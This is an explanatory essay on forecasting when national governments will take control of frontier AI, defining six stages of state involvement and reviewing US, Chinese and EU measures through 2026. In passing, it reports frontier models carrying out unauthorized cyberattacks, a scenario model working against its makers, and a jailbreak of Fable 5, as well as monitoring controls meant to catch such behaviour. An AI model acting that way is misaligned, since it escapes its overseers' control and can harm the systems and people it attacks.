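# Forecasting when national governments will take up control of frontier AI

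## What is being forecast, and why the window is two to five years

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few companies that build them. A general-purpose model can draft a contract, write software, answer a question about virology and search a network for security holes, without its developer having to build a separate product for each. National-level governance of frontier AI is action by a central government to oversee, restrict, direct or own its development, which excludes company policies and the laws of individual US states. Forecasting when governments will take up control of frontier AI means estimating when a central government will come to regard frontier AI as a serious matter, and when it will go on to impose binding rules or direct development itself.

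Two years ago, people knew AI mainly for looking things up and making images. Today's frontier models solve complex, multi-step problems on their own and write their developers' internal code, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Most of the developers are American, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. China has its own private and semi-private laboratories. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes a party-state with far more leverage over them than Washington has over its companies, and therefore less need to seize them.

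### Why a government might treat it differently from other software

Governments leave most software under its makers' control, subject to general law. The arguments for treating frontier AI differently concern its military use and the risks of misuse, loss of control and concentration of power.

The most sweeping argument is military. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at an AI laboratory, argued in *Situational Awareness*, chapter *IV. The Project* (2024), that superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans) could make a lead of months decisive in war and would probably leave the entire US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s. In December 2026 AI companies still described such systems as yet to come, so the argument depends on predicting both that superintelligence will arrive and what it will do in war. A more modest version doesn't depend on superintelligence. Armed forces and intelligence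 agencies want the best models for work they already do, and a supplier may refuse, as Anthropic did in its early 2026 dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons.

Misuse is a more immediate danger. A model that finds software flaws for a bank's security team can also find them for a thief, and biological knowledge can likewise be used to protect or to harm. In 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Mythos from the general public and gave it only to selected technology companies and organizations responsible for critical software. The Cairo Review treats this as conceding the central premise behind state control, that some capabilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch. That may be right, but the decision also supports the opposite view, that firms can manage the danger themselves, and President Trump has encouraged such "self-policing".

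Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people running it and they cannot stop or correct it. The Associated Press reports that frontier models have already carried out unauthorized cyberattacks, a milder form of this. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four.

Another question is who would command such systems. Aschenbrenner thought it quite plausible that the chief executive of a private laboratory could overthrow the US government, and concluded that only the state has a suitable chain of command. The same worry applies to state control. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario of the arrival of superintelligence, with two endings. In the happier one, as summarized in the short version, a small committee of company leaders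 and government officials ends up with power over the fate of humanity, and things go well largely because the committee happens not to abuse that power.

These concerns call for different policies. A government motivated by military need will want more capable models sooner and in-house, while one that fears loss of control may want to delay the next training run. There are also strong reasons to leave the industry alone. Trump regards it as critical to global competition and as a driver of the stock market. A direct takeover of a leading laboratory would also raise questions of compensation, intellectual property, antitrust and constitutional law that would be difficult to resolve quickly, according to The Cairo Review.

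### Three dates

A good deal of confusion about timing comes from running three dates together:

- the date on which a capability arrives, for instance the day a model can find and exploit unknown software flaws without help;
- the date on which a government takes the matter seriously, in the sense that its leaders spend time, money or political credit on it;
- the date on which the government acts with binding force, so that a developer who disobeys faces a penalty or loses the power to proceed.

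They need not come in this order. In Aschenbrenner's example of the atomic bomb, the US government paid some attention two years before it took serious action, and both came before the weapon. Einstein's letter reached the president in 1939 and a committee on uranium followed, but the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of research money. In March 1941 the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored the British report for months, and the full-scale effort began only in December. In his other example, Covid, the threat came first, and the United States went from public dismissal to a national shutdown and trillions of dollars in spending within weeks.

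Aschenbrenner concludes from both cases that governments act late and then all at once. But he chose two cases that ended in enormous government action, so a forecaster cannot use them to estimate how often a government notices a danger and then does little.

Political attention to AI may not produce binding rules for some time, even after a bill passes. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a bipartisan draft called the SAFE AI Act, which would let the Commerce Secretary block the release of a dangerous model. The secretary's emergency powers to halt models would start almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If the draft became law in January 2027, most of it would not take effect until July 2028. Someone who predicts "regulation by 2028" therefore has to say whether they mean the date the president signs the law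 or the date its duties begin.

### Where the short windows came from

The expectation that all three dates might fall within a few years owes much to Aschenbrenner's essay and to *AI 2027*. Both put them very close together. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.)

| | Situational Awareness (2024) | *AI 2027* (2025) |
|---|---|---|
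| Capability arrives | AI agents begin to automate software engineering and other office work widely, 2027–28 | AI that outdoes the best human coders, March 2027 |
| Government takes it seriously | Washington's mood turns somber, around 2026–27 | AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities, February 2027 |
| Government takes a share of control | A government AGI project is under way, between late 2026 and 2028 | Officials join company leaders on an oversight committee, October 2027 |

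Aschenbrenner expected a gradual consensus and a shock to bring the government in. Capabilities would leap, AI companies would grow too large to overlook, and scientists, executives and officials would one after another come to believe that AGI was close. Somewhere along the way there would be a frightening event, perhaps a model helping novices make biological weapons, or the discovery that Chinese spies had penetrated the American laboratories. He expected the result to resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and did not insist on literal nationalization. Laboratories would "voluntarily" agree to merge, and Congress would approve the money. He admitted that much depended on how the consensus formed and which warnings came first.

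In *AI 2027*, the government becomes involved in the leading (fictional) AI company through a contract. After China steals one of the company's models, the White House adds military and intelligence staff to its security team. A few months later, the company's contract with the Defense Department requires security clearances for people who work on its models. A cabinet member raises the idea of nationalizing the company, but others call it premature. The joint oversight committee follows in October, after a whistleblower tells the press that the newest model may be working against its makers.

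Both accounts forecast state direction of AI, not a regulator writing and enforcing rules, so they offer little help in predicting when a statute will pass. Aschenbrenner said he feared regulation would not be up to the task. *AI 2027* also claimed less precision than its title suggests. It later added a note that 2027 had been its single most likely year for AGI and that its median estimates were somewhat later. It also said that events during 2027 could plausibly move up to about five times slower or faster than in the story.

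The range of two to five years is best read as a bracket around estimates of this kind, not one author's forecast. It is wide enough to include both the dramatic dates and some of the longer medians. The Cairo Review reaches a similar "late-2020s window" for different reasons: company safety thresholds are taking effect, defense and intelligence agencies want access, the laboratories need government help with chips and power, and rivalry with China makes every advance a security matter. Other forecasters look further ahead. In *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney report that workshop participants gave a median probability of 34% to a government-led project by 2035.

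### A window that moves

"Two to five years" means little without a starting date. Counted from 2024, it runs from 2026 to 2029. Counted from December 2026, it runs from December 2028 to December 2031. Someone who used the same phrase both times would have moved both ends of the window more than two years later.

The phrase is also ambiguous about when the event has to happen. Suppose, for illustration, that an event has a 20% chance of happening each year until it happens. The chance that it happens within two years is then 1 − 0.8² = 36%, and the chance that it happens within five years is 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%. The chance that it happens after the second year but by the end of the fifth is the difference, 31%. A "two to five year" forecast could mean any of these. Giving one cumulative probability for December 2028 and another for December 2031 removes the ambiguity.

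By the same arithmetic, a forecaster can slide the window forward in good faith. If a year passes without the event and nothing else changes, the chance for the next two years is still 36%. But the chance that the event happens by the original two-year deadline has dropped to 20%, and a forecaster who gives only the sliding forecast never has to report that drop.

December 2028 is also a convenient date because it falls between the next presidential election and the inauguration in January 2029, so only the shorter forecast concerns the present administration.

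The United States has already reached the first of six stages of state involvement, which run from a place on the political agenda to state ownership. The president has signed a voluntary accord with the heads of six technology companies and announced a federal "Super Intelligence Force" (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll from that month's midterm elections in which more than half of the voters polled said that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice.

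### American terms

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. A president can issue one quickly because it needs no vote in Congress, and a later president can withdraw it as quickly. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) illustrates the limits of such orders with the one of September 29, 2026, which told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they had written "artificial intelligence". The order changed no statute, put no obligation on private parties and carried no penalty. Forecasters could still misread recent federal documents because of it, since "super intelligence" in them may just mean AI.

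A presidential order has more force over companies when it rests on a statute that gives the president power over them. The statute mentioned most often is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president steer private industry for national defense. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used it to require developers of powerful models to give the government their safety-test results and information about large computing clusters. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the White House goes further and draws up a contingency plan to use the Act to take data centers from the trailing companies and give them to the leading one.

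New statutes have to get past the filibuster and the veto. Senators can filibuster a bill by refusing to end debate, and for most bills it takes 60 of the 100 votes to end it. Lau and colleagues give the Democrats 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats in the Congress that meets in January 2027, so a united Democratic party would need four Republican senators. The president can veto a bill that both chambers have passed. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member votes. The Democrats would be 11 votes short in the Senate and as many as 31 in the House. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds bipartisan interest in several areas but calls the scope and timing of any laws uncertain because of these voting thresholds.

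The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the federal office that assesses frontier models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department, and MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that it was formerly the US AI Safety Institute. By November 2026 it had been renamed CAISSI, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's primary point of contact in the government for testing. Hashim and colleagues still call it CAISI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the office has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, has no permanent head, and has stopped publishing its research. A law that gave the office the power to block models would also have to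 provide more money and staff.

### The order of the work

A forecaster first defines the event precisely enough that two people reading the same news would agree on whether it had happened. The forecaster then checks what governments have already done, since some events that sound like future ones have already happened. The next step is to identify the triggers, meaning the capabilities, incidents and foreign developments that lead a government to act, and estimate when each may occur. The forecaster adds to each date the expected lag between the trigger and the government's action. Other people's forecasts are more useful at this point than at the start, when they would tend to anchor the estimate. The forecaster then combines the pieces into a probability for December 2028 and another for December 2031, and writes down in advance which observable facts would raise or lower them.

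## Turning "serious policy question" into events that can be dated

Nobody can score a forecast that frontier AI will have become "a serious policy question" in Washington by December 2028, because readers who agree about every fact could still disagree about whether it came true. One might say that frontier AI already was a serious policy question in 2023, when President Biden signed his order on AI, while another might say that it won't be one until a company loses the right to release a model.

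The wording has to specify which body acts, by what kind of instrument, towards which companies, and by what date, and name someone to decide doubtful cases, if two people are to apply it the same way. "Serious" specifies none of this. It is also a matter of degree, and a probability needs an event that either happens or doesn't. Anderson-Samways and Delaney, who ran their forecasting workshop for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), had the same problem. They rejected some definitions of a government-led project as too vague. Other definitions treated state involvement as a continuous quantity, which would have made it hard for participants to give a number.

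### Six stages and their tests

A forecaster who wants to keep the gradations can cut them into several yes-or-no events.

| Stage | Test | Date to record |
|---|---|---|
| 1. On the agenda | Within twelve months, the head of government, legislative leaders and a ministry each take a formal step on frontier AI, such as signing an order, scheduling a vote or opening an office | The last of the three steps |
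| 2. Voluntary arrangements | The government and at least two frontier developers publish an agreement with specific undertakings, which a developer can leave without legal penalty | Publication |
| 3. Binding disclosure | National law obliges frontier developers to hand over information about their models, or the models themselves, on pain of a penalty | The day the duty begins |
| 4. Power to block | A national authority can lawfully forbid or halt a frontier training run or release | The day the power takes effect |
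| 5. Operational direction | Officials use legal or contractual authority to decide what a frontier developer trains, how it allots computing power or whom it must supply | The first such decision |
| 6. Ownership or a state-led project | The government takes a majority of the votes in a frontier developer, or starts a frontier training project that it can stop and whose model it will possess | The purchase, or the start of training |

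Some of the thresholds are arbitrary. Stage 1 could require action within six months, and stage 2 could require three developers. It matters more that the forecaster fixes them before the news arrives. Because stage 1 requires three separate bodies to act, a single speech or one enthusiastic senator doesn't count.

The stages run from less control to more, but a government does not have to pass through them in order. The United States could reach stage 4 before stage 3, because the draft SAFE AI Act would bring in its emergency powers first. Each stage therefore needs its own probability.

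### Control without ownership

A government can control a company in many ways without buying it, and most of them come in weaker and stronger versions. For example, it can require companies to report large computing clusters (stage 3), require a permit to use more than a set amount of computing power (stage 4), or decide who gets to use that computing power (stage 5). Taking over the clusters would count as stage 6 only if the government also ran a frontier project on them.

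Supervision can also fall at different stages. The US nuclear regulator keeps resident inspectors at power plants. Similar inspectors at AI laboratories, with a legal right to information, would belong to stage 3. Government-appointed directors would belong to stage 5 once they decided what the company trained. Security clearances for researchers and stricter cybersecurity rules would count at stage 4 if the law required them before a company could begin training, but they don't fit any stage by themselves.

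Headlines are most likely to mislead when they report that a government is buying shares. The federal government already owns part of the chipmaker Intel, and The Cairo Review reports that Trump was also interested in public stakes in leading AI laboratories. A 10% stake with no special rights would not reach any of the stages, even if it looked like nationalization. A "golden share", which lets its holder veto major decisions, would reach stage 4 if the veto covered training or release. A majority stake, like the one the government took in General Motors in 2009, would be stage 6.

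The Cairo Review expects Washington to take three steps before it seriously considers a takeover. The first is visibility, meaning reports, model evaluations and disclosure of computing clusters. This is stage 2 if companies cooperate voluntarily and stage 3 if the law requires it. The second is conditional permission, in which the government gains a say over releases and over who may use risky cyber or biological capabilities. This is stage 4 if it has a legal basis. The third is operational integration, which includes classified development, priority access to chips and power, and capacity that the government directs. Most of this is stage 5, but the step also includes heavy reliance on defense contracts, which would not by itself let officials decide what a company trains.

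### How others have worded the question

Several published questions are about whether a new statute will pass. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* had a deadline of the end of 2025. To count, a bill had to become law, mention AI explicitly, create binding requirements, and target AI rather than technology in general. Binding requirements could be mandatory standards for performance, safety or transparency, prohibited uses, or compliance rules with an enforcer. Executive orders, new agency rules under existing law, research funding, study committees and definitions alone did not count. No such law passed by the deadline, so the question resolved No.

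The prediction market Kalshi has a contract on what sounds like the same event, and ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?* reproduces its rules. The law must restrict products that use large language models, the technology behind chatbots. It can forbid their creation, limit how companies train them, rule out certain uses, or restrict trade in them with foreigners. A law that only made developers publish their safety tests would meet the RAND Forecasting Initiative's standard but not Kalshi's. A ban on selling chatbots to one country would meet Kalshi's, though it would leave training and release at home untouched and so reach none of the six stages. A rival market, Polymarket, leaves out foreign trade but counts laws that require human oversight of AI systems, according to ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?*

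The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, was a borderline case for Kalshi's 2025 contract. The Act criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent and notes that AI can produce them. Robinhood's *AI regulation becomes federal law in 2025* explains that the contract stayed open because the Act governs publication and not language models. But a ban on making such images with language models would have resolved the contract to Yes, and few people would call that taking up control of frontier AI.

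People bet play money on Manifold's question *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?* Both laws and executive orders count, but only if they are meant to make it illegal for frontier companies to publish dangerous models. One user asked whether "frontier AI companies" meant the four founders of an industry forum or anyone with a leading model.

Other questions concern nationalization. Hard nationalization is state ownership or seizure of a company, and soft nationalization is state control of its key decisions without ownership. Manifold's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* turns both into tests with a deadline of January 1, 2030. The hard version requires majority federal ownership and voting rights, or comprehensive control. Comprehensive control means that most of four things are true: the staff are federal employees with clearances, the government appoints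 or approves the executives, it owns and classifies the research, and it alone may distribute the products. The soft version requires at least two of three categories of control, and a single condition is enough to fill a category:

- management, for instance permanent government liaisons with broad oversight authority, or two government seats on the board;
- operations, for instance licenses for large training runs, or cybersecurity rules stricter than the industry's usual ones;
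- finance, for instance a government veto share, or a cap on investors' profits.

This scoring gives some odd results. If Congress put permanent overseers in the laboratories and imposed special cybersecurity rules, the question would resolve Yes, even though officials would not direct the companies' work. Requiring a federal license for every large training run would give the government much more power, but the question would resolve No because the requirement would fall under only the operations category. Metaculus' *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?* (2024) also separates soft from hard nationalization, company by company.

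Manifold's *America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029* is vaguer because it asks whether the government will assume "ownership or control" of a major laboratory without defining control. Another Manifold question, *By what year will the first AI lab be nationalized*, counts a government project that becomes the country's leading laboratory, but excludes a relationship like the government's with its military contractors. Aschenbrenner predicted almost exactly that relationship, so his forecast could come true without the question resolving Yes.

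The hardest phrase to resolve is "meaningful policy action", which comes from a workshop that the forecasting site Metaculus held with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. Aldred (2023), in *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop*, reported a low likelihood of such action in the United States before 2027, meaning action that non-trivially reduces existential risk. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is will disagree about which laws qualify, and no later observation will settle the disagreement. The workshop's numerical forecasts were for narrower policies, such as compulsory reporting of large training runs.

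It also defined a "moderate catastrophe" as a disaster that draws a public statement of concern from a senior official of one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Anyone can check whether an official made such a statement, but the definition is circular for a forecaster who wants to know whether disasters make governments react, because it excludes disasters that officials ignored.

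### The IAPS test and its two hypothetical cases

Anderson-Samways and Delaney count a project as government-led if it meets two conditions. First, the government must decide whether and when to start and stop developing the model. Official authority over those decisions is enough, even if a company does the training and chooses the data. Second, the government must acquire the finished model and be free to deploy it as it sees fit, though others may also have copies. The conditions cover both development and deployment because either can create risks.

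The workshop's question was about the first AI system to make leading teams' research on AI algorithms ten times faster. Participants had to assume that this system is first developed in the United States by the end of 2035, and then estimate the chance that a government-led project builds and acquires it. The workshop's 34% is therefore a conditional probability, not the chance that a government project exists by 2035. A project that reached the goal second would not count.

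Anderson-Samways and Delaney divided such projects into five forms: a consortium of two or more laboratories, a single willing contractor, a single company under legal compulsion, a government laboratory, and nationalization. They defined nationalization more narrowly than usual, as a project that a private laboratory begins and a government laboratory finishes. If the government seized a company the day before training began, the project would count as a government laboratory instead. A company that signed willingly would still count as a willing contractor if the government later used the Defense Production Act to make it prioritize that contract.

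Two hypothetical cases narrowly fail the test. In Case A, the White House receives a daily report on a leading company's training run and can force the run to stop if the president is worried about safety or security. The president never intervenes, and the company trains and deploys its model. This case fails because the government acquires nothing. In Case B, the government has no part in the training, but a law requires any company that trains a model with certain characteristics, such as military importance, to share a copy with the government. This case fails because the government has no say over development. A combination of the two could pass.

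The other wordings would treat the cases roughly as follows.

| Wording | Case A: unused power to halt | Case B: compulsory copy | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | Yes if a new AI statute creates the power; no if it rests on an order or an older law | Yes, if the law is a new AI statute with enforcement | Yes, on the same conditions |
| Kalshi and Polymarket contracts | Doubtful, since a power to halt training may not be a limit on training | No | Doubtful |
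| Soft nationalization (Manifold) | No | No | No, since both concern operations |
| Hard nationalization (Manifold) | No | No | No |
| "Meaningful policy action" (Aldred) | Depends on the judge's view of AI risk | Depends on the same view | Depends on the same view |
| IAPS test (Anderson-Samways and Delaney) | No | No | Possibly yes |
| Six stages | Stage 4, if the power is lawful | Stage 3 | Stages 3 and 4 |

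The combined case could pass as a government-led project under the IAPS test, which accepts authority that officials hold but never use. The same case could still fall short of soft nationalization on Manifold, even though soft nationalization sounds like a weaker condition. It does not reach stage 6 on the six-stage scale, because that stage requires the government to have started the project.

### Rules for awkward cases

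If a government adopts a measure and later repeals it, the stage still counts as reached on the day the measure took effect. The forecaster records separately whether the measure is still in force at the deadline. For example, Biden's reporting duty counts as a past instance of stage 3 because it ended when Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A measure does not count if a court suspends it before anyone has to obey it.

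An unused legal power is enough for stage 4 if it is specific, but stages 5 and 6 require action. An older statute should count only once the government has formally invoked it against an AI developer for the purpose in question. Otherwise, the United States would have reached stage 4 before anyone had built a frontier model, because lawyers can argue that the Defense Production Act of 1950 would already let a president stop a training run.

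Informal pressure is harder to date. In 2026 the US government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's model Fable 5. The Cairo Review found it unclear who had the authority to decide this, and described officials, cloud providers and laboratories improvising the decision. Under the tests above, such an episode reaches stage 4 only if officials identify a legal power behind it. That rule excludes rumors, but it may miss much of the control governments exert, since The Cairo Review expects state control to grow more through improvised responses to crises than through legislation. A forecaster can allow for this by also asking whether credible reports will show that a frontier developer delayed or restricted a model because the government told it to.

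The same rule undercounts China, because Beijing can steer companies through party channels, procurement and administrative guidance, often without a published order. According to the Cairo Review, China may be further from formal nationalization than many American analysts assume, yet closer than the United States to steering its laboratories in practice. Comparing the two countries on stage 6 alone would miss this.

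The European Union counts as one central government for the rules it makes and enforces itself. Otherwise a single EU regulation would be counted as 27 governments acting at once. An international treaty counts for a country only when that country's law requires companies to obey it.

No set of rules will settle every case clearly. In January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, and Washington announced that it would "run the country". Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* recounts that Polymarket nevertheless decided this was not an invasion, because its rules required an offensive intended to establish control over territory. The wording of the rules could easily decide a dispute over "control" of an AI company in the same way. Questions therefore need a named judge and a default answer. Manifold's nationalization question allows up to 30 extra days for an unclear case and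 then resolves No.

### What wording does to a probability

On June 3, 2026, ClearMarket listed Kalshi's contract on AI regulation at 17% and Polymarket's contract on an AI safety bill at 9%, with deadlines a day apart. This eight-point gap is weak evidence of how much Kalshi's clause on foreign trade affected the price. Both markets are small, and Polymarket's price had fallen 21 points in 16 days, from the 30% Orrery recorded on May 18, with no change in the contract's wording.

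A better comparison uses odds from one market on the same day. On one copy of Manifold's nationalization question, the odds were 49% for soft nationalization of OpenAI, 78% for soft nationalization of any frontier company, and 47% for hard nationalization of any frontier company. Play-money odds are poor guides to what will happen, but these had the same site and deadline, and changing either the company or the type of nationalization moved them by about 30 points.

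A forecaster can also calculate how the choice of qualifying events changes the probability. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a qualifying statute by a given date and a 30% chance of a qualifying executive order. The probability is 20% for a question that counts only statutes. For a question that counts either, it is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 44% if the two events are independent. It falls to 30% if a statute would pass only when the president had also issued an order, and rises to 50% if the two would never occur together because each made the other unnecessary.

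## What governments had done by December 2026

The United States reached stage 3, binding disclosure, in early 2024 but fell below it within a year. By December 2026 it had only voluntary arrangements with its frontier developers, while China and the European Union each had the legal power to keep a model off their markets. Because the United States has already regulated frontier AI once, a forecast has to estimate when it will do so again.

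### The reporting duty of 2023 and its repeal

Stage 2 came first, in July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, with no legal penalty for breaking them. The commitments included testing models before release and protecting their weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy).

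Biden's Executive Order 14110 followed on October 30. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The reports had to cover the training, the protection of the model's weights, safety-test results and large computing clusters. The measure is in stage 3 because the Defense Production Act lets the government prosecute a company that willfully withholds information.

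The reporting duty in Biden's executive order gave no official the power to stop the development or release of a model, so a company could have reported an alarming test result one day and released the model the next. The Biden-Harris Administration's *Fact Sheet* (2024) reported that agencies had completed all of the order's more than one hundred first-year tasks on schedule. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not made it final when the administration changed. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, ending the reporting duty after slightly less than twelve months.

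The Cairo Review argues that the order mattered despite its repeal, because it normalized the idea that large models and computing clusters are security assets that the state may inspect. The speed of the repeal is evidence against this, but seventeen months later Trump's own government was arranging early access to the same companies' models.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had already deployed its model Claude in government and classified systems when its dispute with the Pentagon began in early 2026. The company was willing to support lawful national-security work except mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon reportedly objected to those exceptions.

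The military's best argument is that elected officials and the law decide what the armed forces may do, and that a supplier with a veto over lawful operations becomes an unelected part of the chain of command. A possible reply on the company's behalf is that suppliers may ordinarily choose what they sell, and that surveillance law was written when nobody could read millions of messages cheaply. This reply doesn't directly answer the military's argument, because it is about whether the existing rules are good enough rather than who should decide.

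The dispute does not yet count toward any stage on the six-stage scale. It would have reached stage 5 if officials had used a legal power to make Anthropic supply its AI for the uses it had refused. The Cairo Review reports no such order, but predicts that officials who meet a refusal will look for such a power in procurement rules, export controls, security classifications or the Defense Production Act.

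Cooperation also continued despite the quarrel. By June the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, and according to the Cairo Review, Anthropic had engineers working inside the agency. A government that can get most of what it wants by agreement has less reason to compel anyone, so this should slightly lower a forecaster's estimate for stage 5.

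### The June order and the restriction on Fable 5

In late May 2026 the White House withdrew an executive order on frontier models shortly before it was due, then issued a slightly modified version in June. The order created a 30-day channel through which developers can give the government access to a model before its release. Officials test the model against classified benchmarks and keep the company's information confidential. Participation is voluntary, and the order rejected licensing.

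An order is also a one-sided offer, so it doesn't reach stage 2 by itself. Commerce did have voluntary evaluation arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic. It posted a web page announcing that xAI, Google and Microsoft had joined them, then took the page down. The Cairo Review interprets the removal as a sign of how sensitive the subject was inside the administration.

The channel may not be fully voluntary in practice. Several AI executives reportedly believe that the government expects early access and continuing consultation around major launches, regardless of the order's terms. If they are right, companies are undergoing something like a pre-release review that no law requires. However, the evidence is secondhand, and executives who want to keep federal contracts may feel obliged to grant requests that officials consider optional.

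The restriction on Claude Fable 5, the publicly available version of Anthropic's Mythos 5, was the first test of the arrangement. According to Anthropic, the government believed it had learned of a way to "jailbreak" the model, or get around its safeguards. Amazon Web Services had reportedly alerted officials, who gave no evidence or specifics. Anthropic said the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions, but the government still had access restricted for a time.

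This was in effect a stage 4 event, since a developer judged its model ready and the government held it back, but it doesn't count on the scale until someone identifies the legal power that officials used. A forecasting question that required only credible reports of such a restriction would already have resolved yes.

The Cairo Review predicts that the affair will strengthen the case for formal powers, because pressure for new authority builds once such a gap is visible. That is plausible over several years, but it did not happen in the following months. The next major federal measure on frontier safety created no new authority.

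### The accord of September 29

That measure was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories besides Trump as the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The text takes up a single page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces its main clauses, under which each company undertakes to:

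- run internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment, and that keep it from hacking into other systems;
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess them too;
- set up an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

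These four undertakings are specific enough for stage 2, but the reports go to the company's own board, and nothing in the undertakings obliges a company to show them to the government. There is also no common auditor or agreed testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies could both keep their word while passing audits of very different difficulty.

Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign the accord. Their companies' absence from the accord matters because both are cloud providers, and the Fable 5 affair suggests that a cloud provider may be the first to notice misuse of a model.

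Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories also accepted that it might make sense to turn the four steps into law as the technology develops, which is more useful to a forecaster than either description. A company that has agreed to outside audits can still fight a bill that requires them, but it will find it harder to argue that they are unworkable.

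### Other federal measures

On the same day, Trump signed the order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal documents. It also called for a proposed federal definition of the new term within 60 days, by November 28. A definition does not bind developers by itself, but lawmakers could use it in a later statute to specify which companies are covered.

At the signing, Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee on AI safety, but he didn't name members or explain how it would work. The "Super Intelligence Force" he has since announced belongs in stage 1. An office like this can coordinate agencies and call chief executives, but it would need a statute to order a developer to do anything.

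After Trump's summit with President Xi Jinping in September, the United States and China agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Amodei has applauded the White House for encouraging further cooperation, but a commentary in Common Dreams describes Trump as rejecting cooperation and agreeing only to the channel. It quotes him as saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." The Cairo Review, writing before the summit, expected the planned dialogue to be useful mainly for managing crises. Neither the channel nor the dialogue obliges a company to do anything, so neither reaches a stage.

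The binding federal rules concern chips. Lau and colleagues report that on November 16 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centers. Such export controls affect who can build a frontier model, but they leave American developers free to train and release what they like, so they also fall outside the scale.

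California, New York and Illinois have passed their own frontier AI laws. These don't count as national action, but they can hasten or delay it. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a group that wants compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that the states were increasing the pressure on Congress to act. But a legislator could also conclude that California's disclosure rules already cover the same companies and that a federal version can wait.

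### China

Since August 15, 2023, China's Interim Measures for generative AI services have required companies that want to offer the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithm with the authorities. Regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules. This gives the state a lawful say over which chatbots reach the public, which meets the stage 4 test for release.

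The Measures are still an odd fit, because they mostly regulate content, including politically unwelcome content, and exempt research and development that the public cannot use. A laboratory could train a model with alarming cyber capabilities and use it internally without filing anything under them.

The Cairo Review gives more weight to state steering, which can also mean pairing a laboratory with a state-owned enterprise or influencing how much computing power it gets. The Chinese agency that supervises the largest state-owned enterprises has pushed them to invest in computing and support open-source work, which draws private developers into national projects while leaving them privately owned. Beijing has a reason not to take them over, because its leading laboratories depend on elite engineers who might leave if they had to work in a state bureaucracy. A 2025 law also reaffirmed the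 place of private firms in the economy.

It is hard to tell whether steering amounts to stage 5. The Cairo Review lists computing allocation and administrative guidance among the tools Beijing already has. It also lists controlled allocation and direct instructions among the tougher measures Beijing would use in a crisis, which suggests that they are not yet routine. Stage 5 remains a doubtful case without a datable decision in which Beijing told a particular laboratory what to train.

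### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. Every developer that puts one on the European market must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order, the developer must also notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents.

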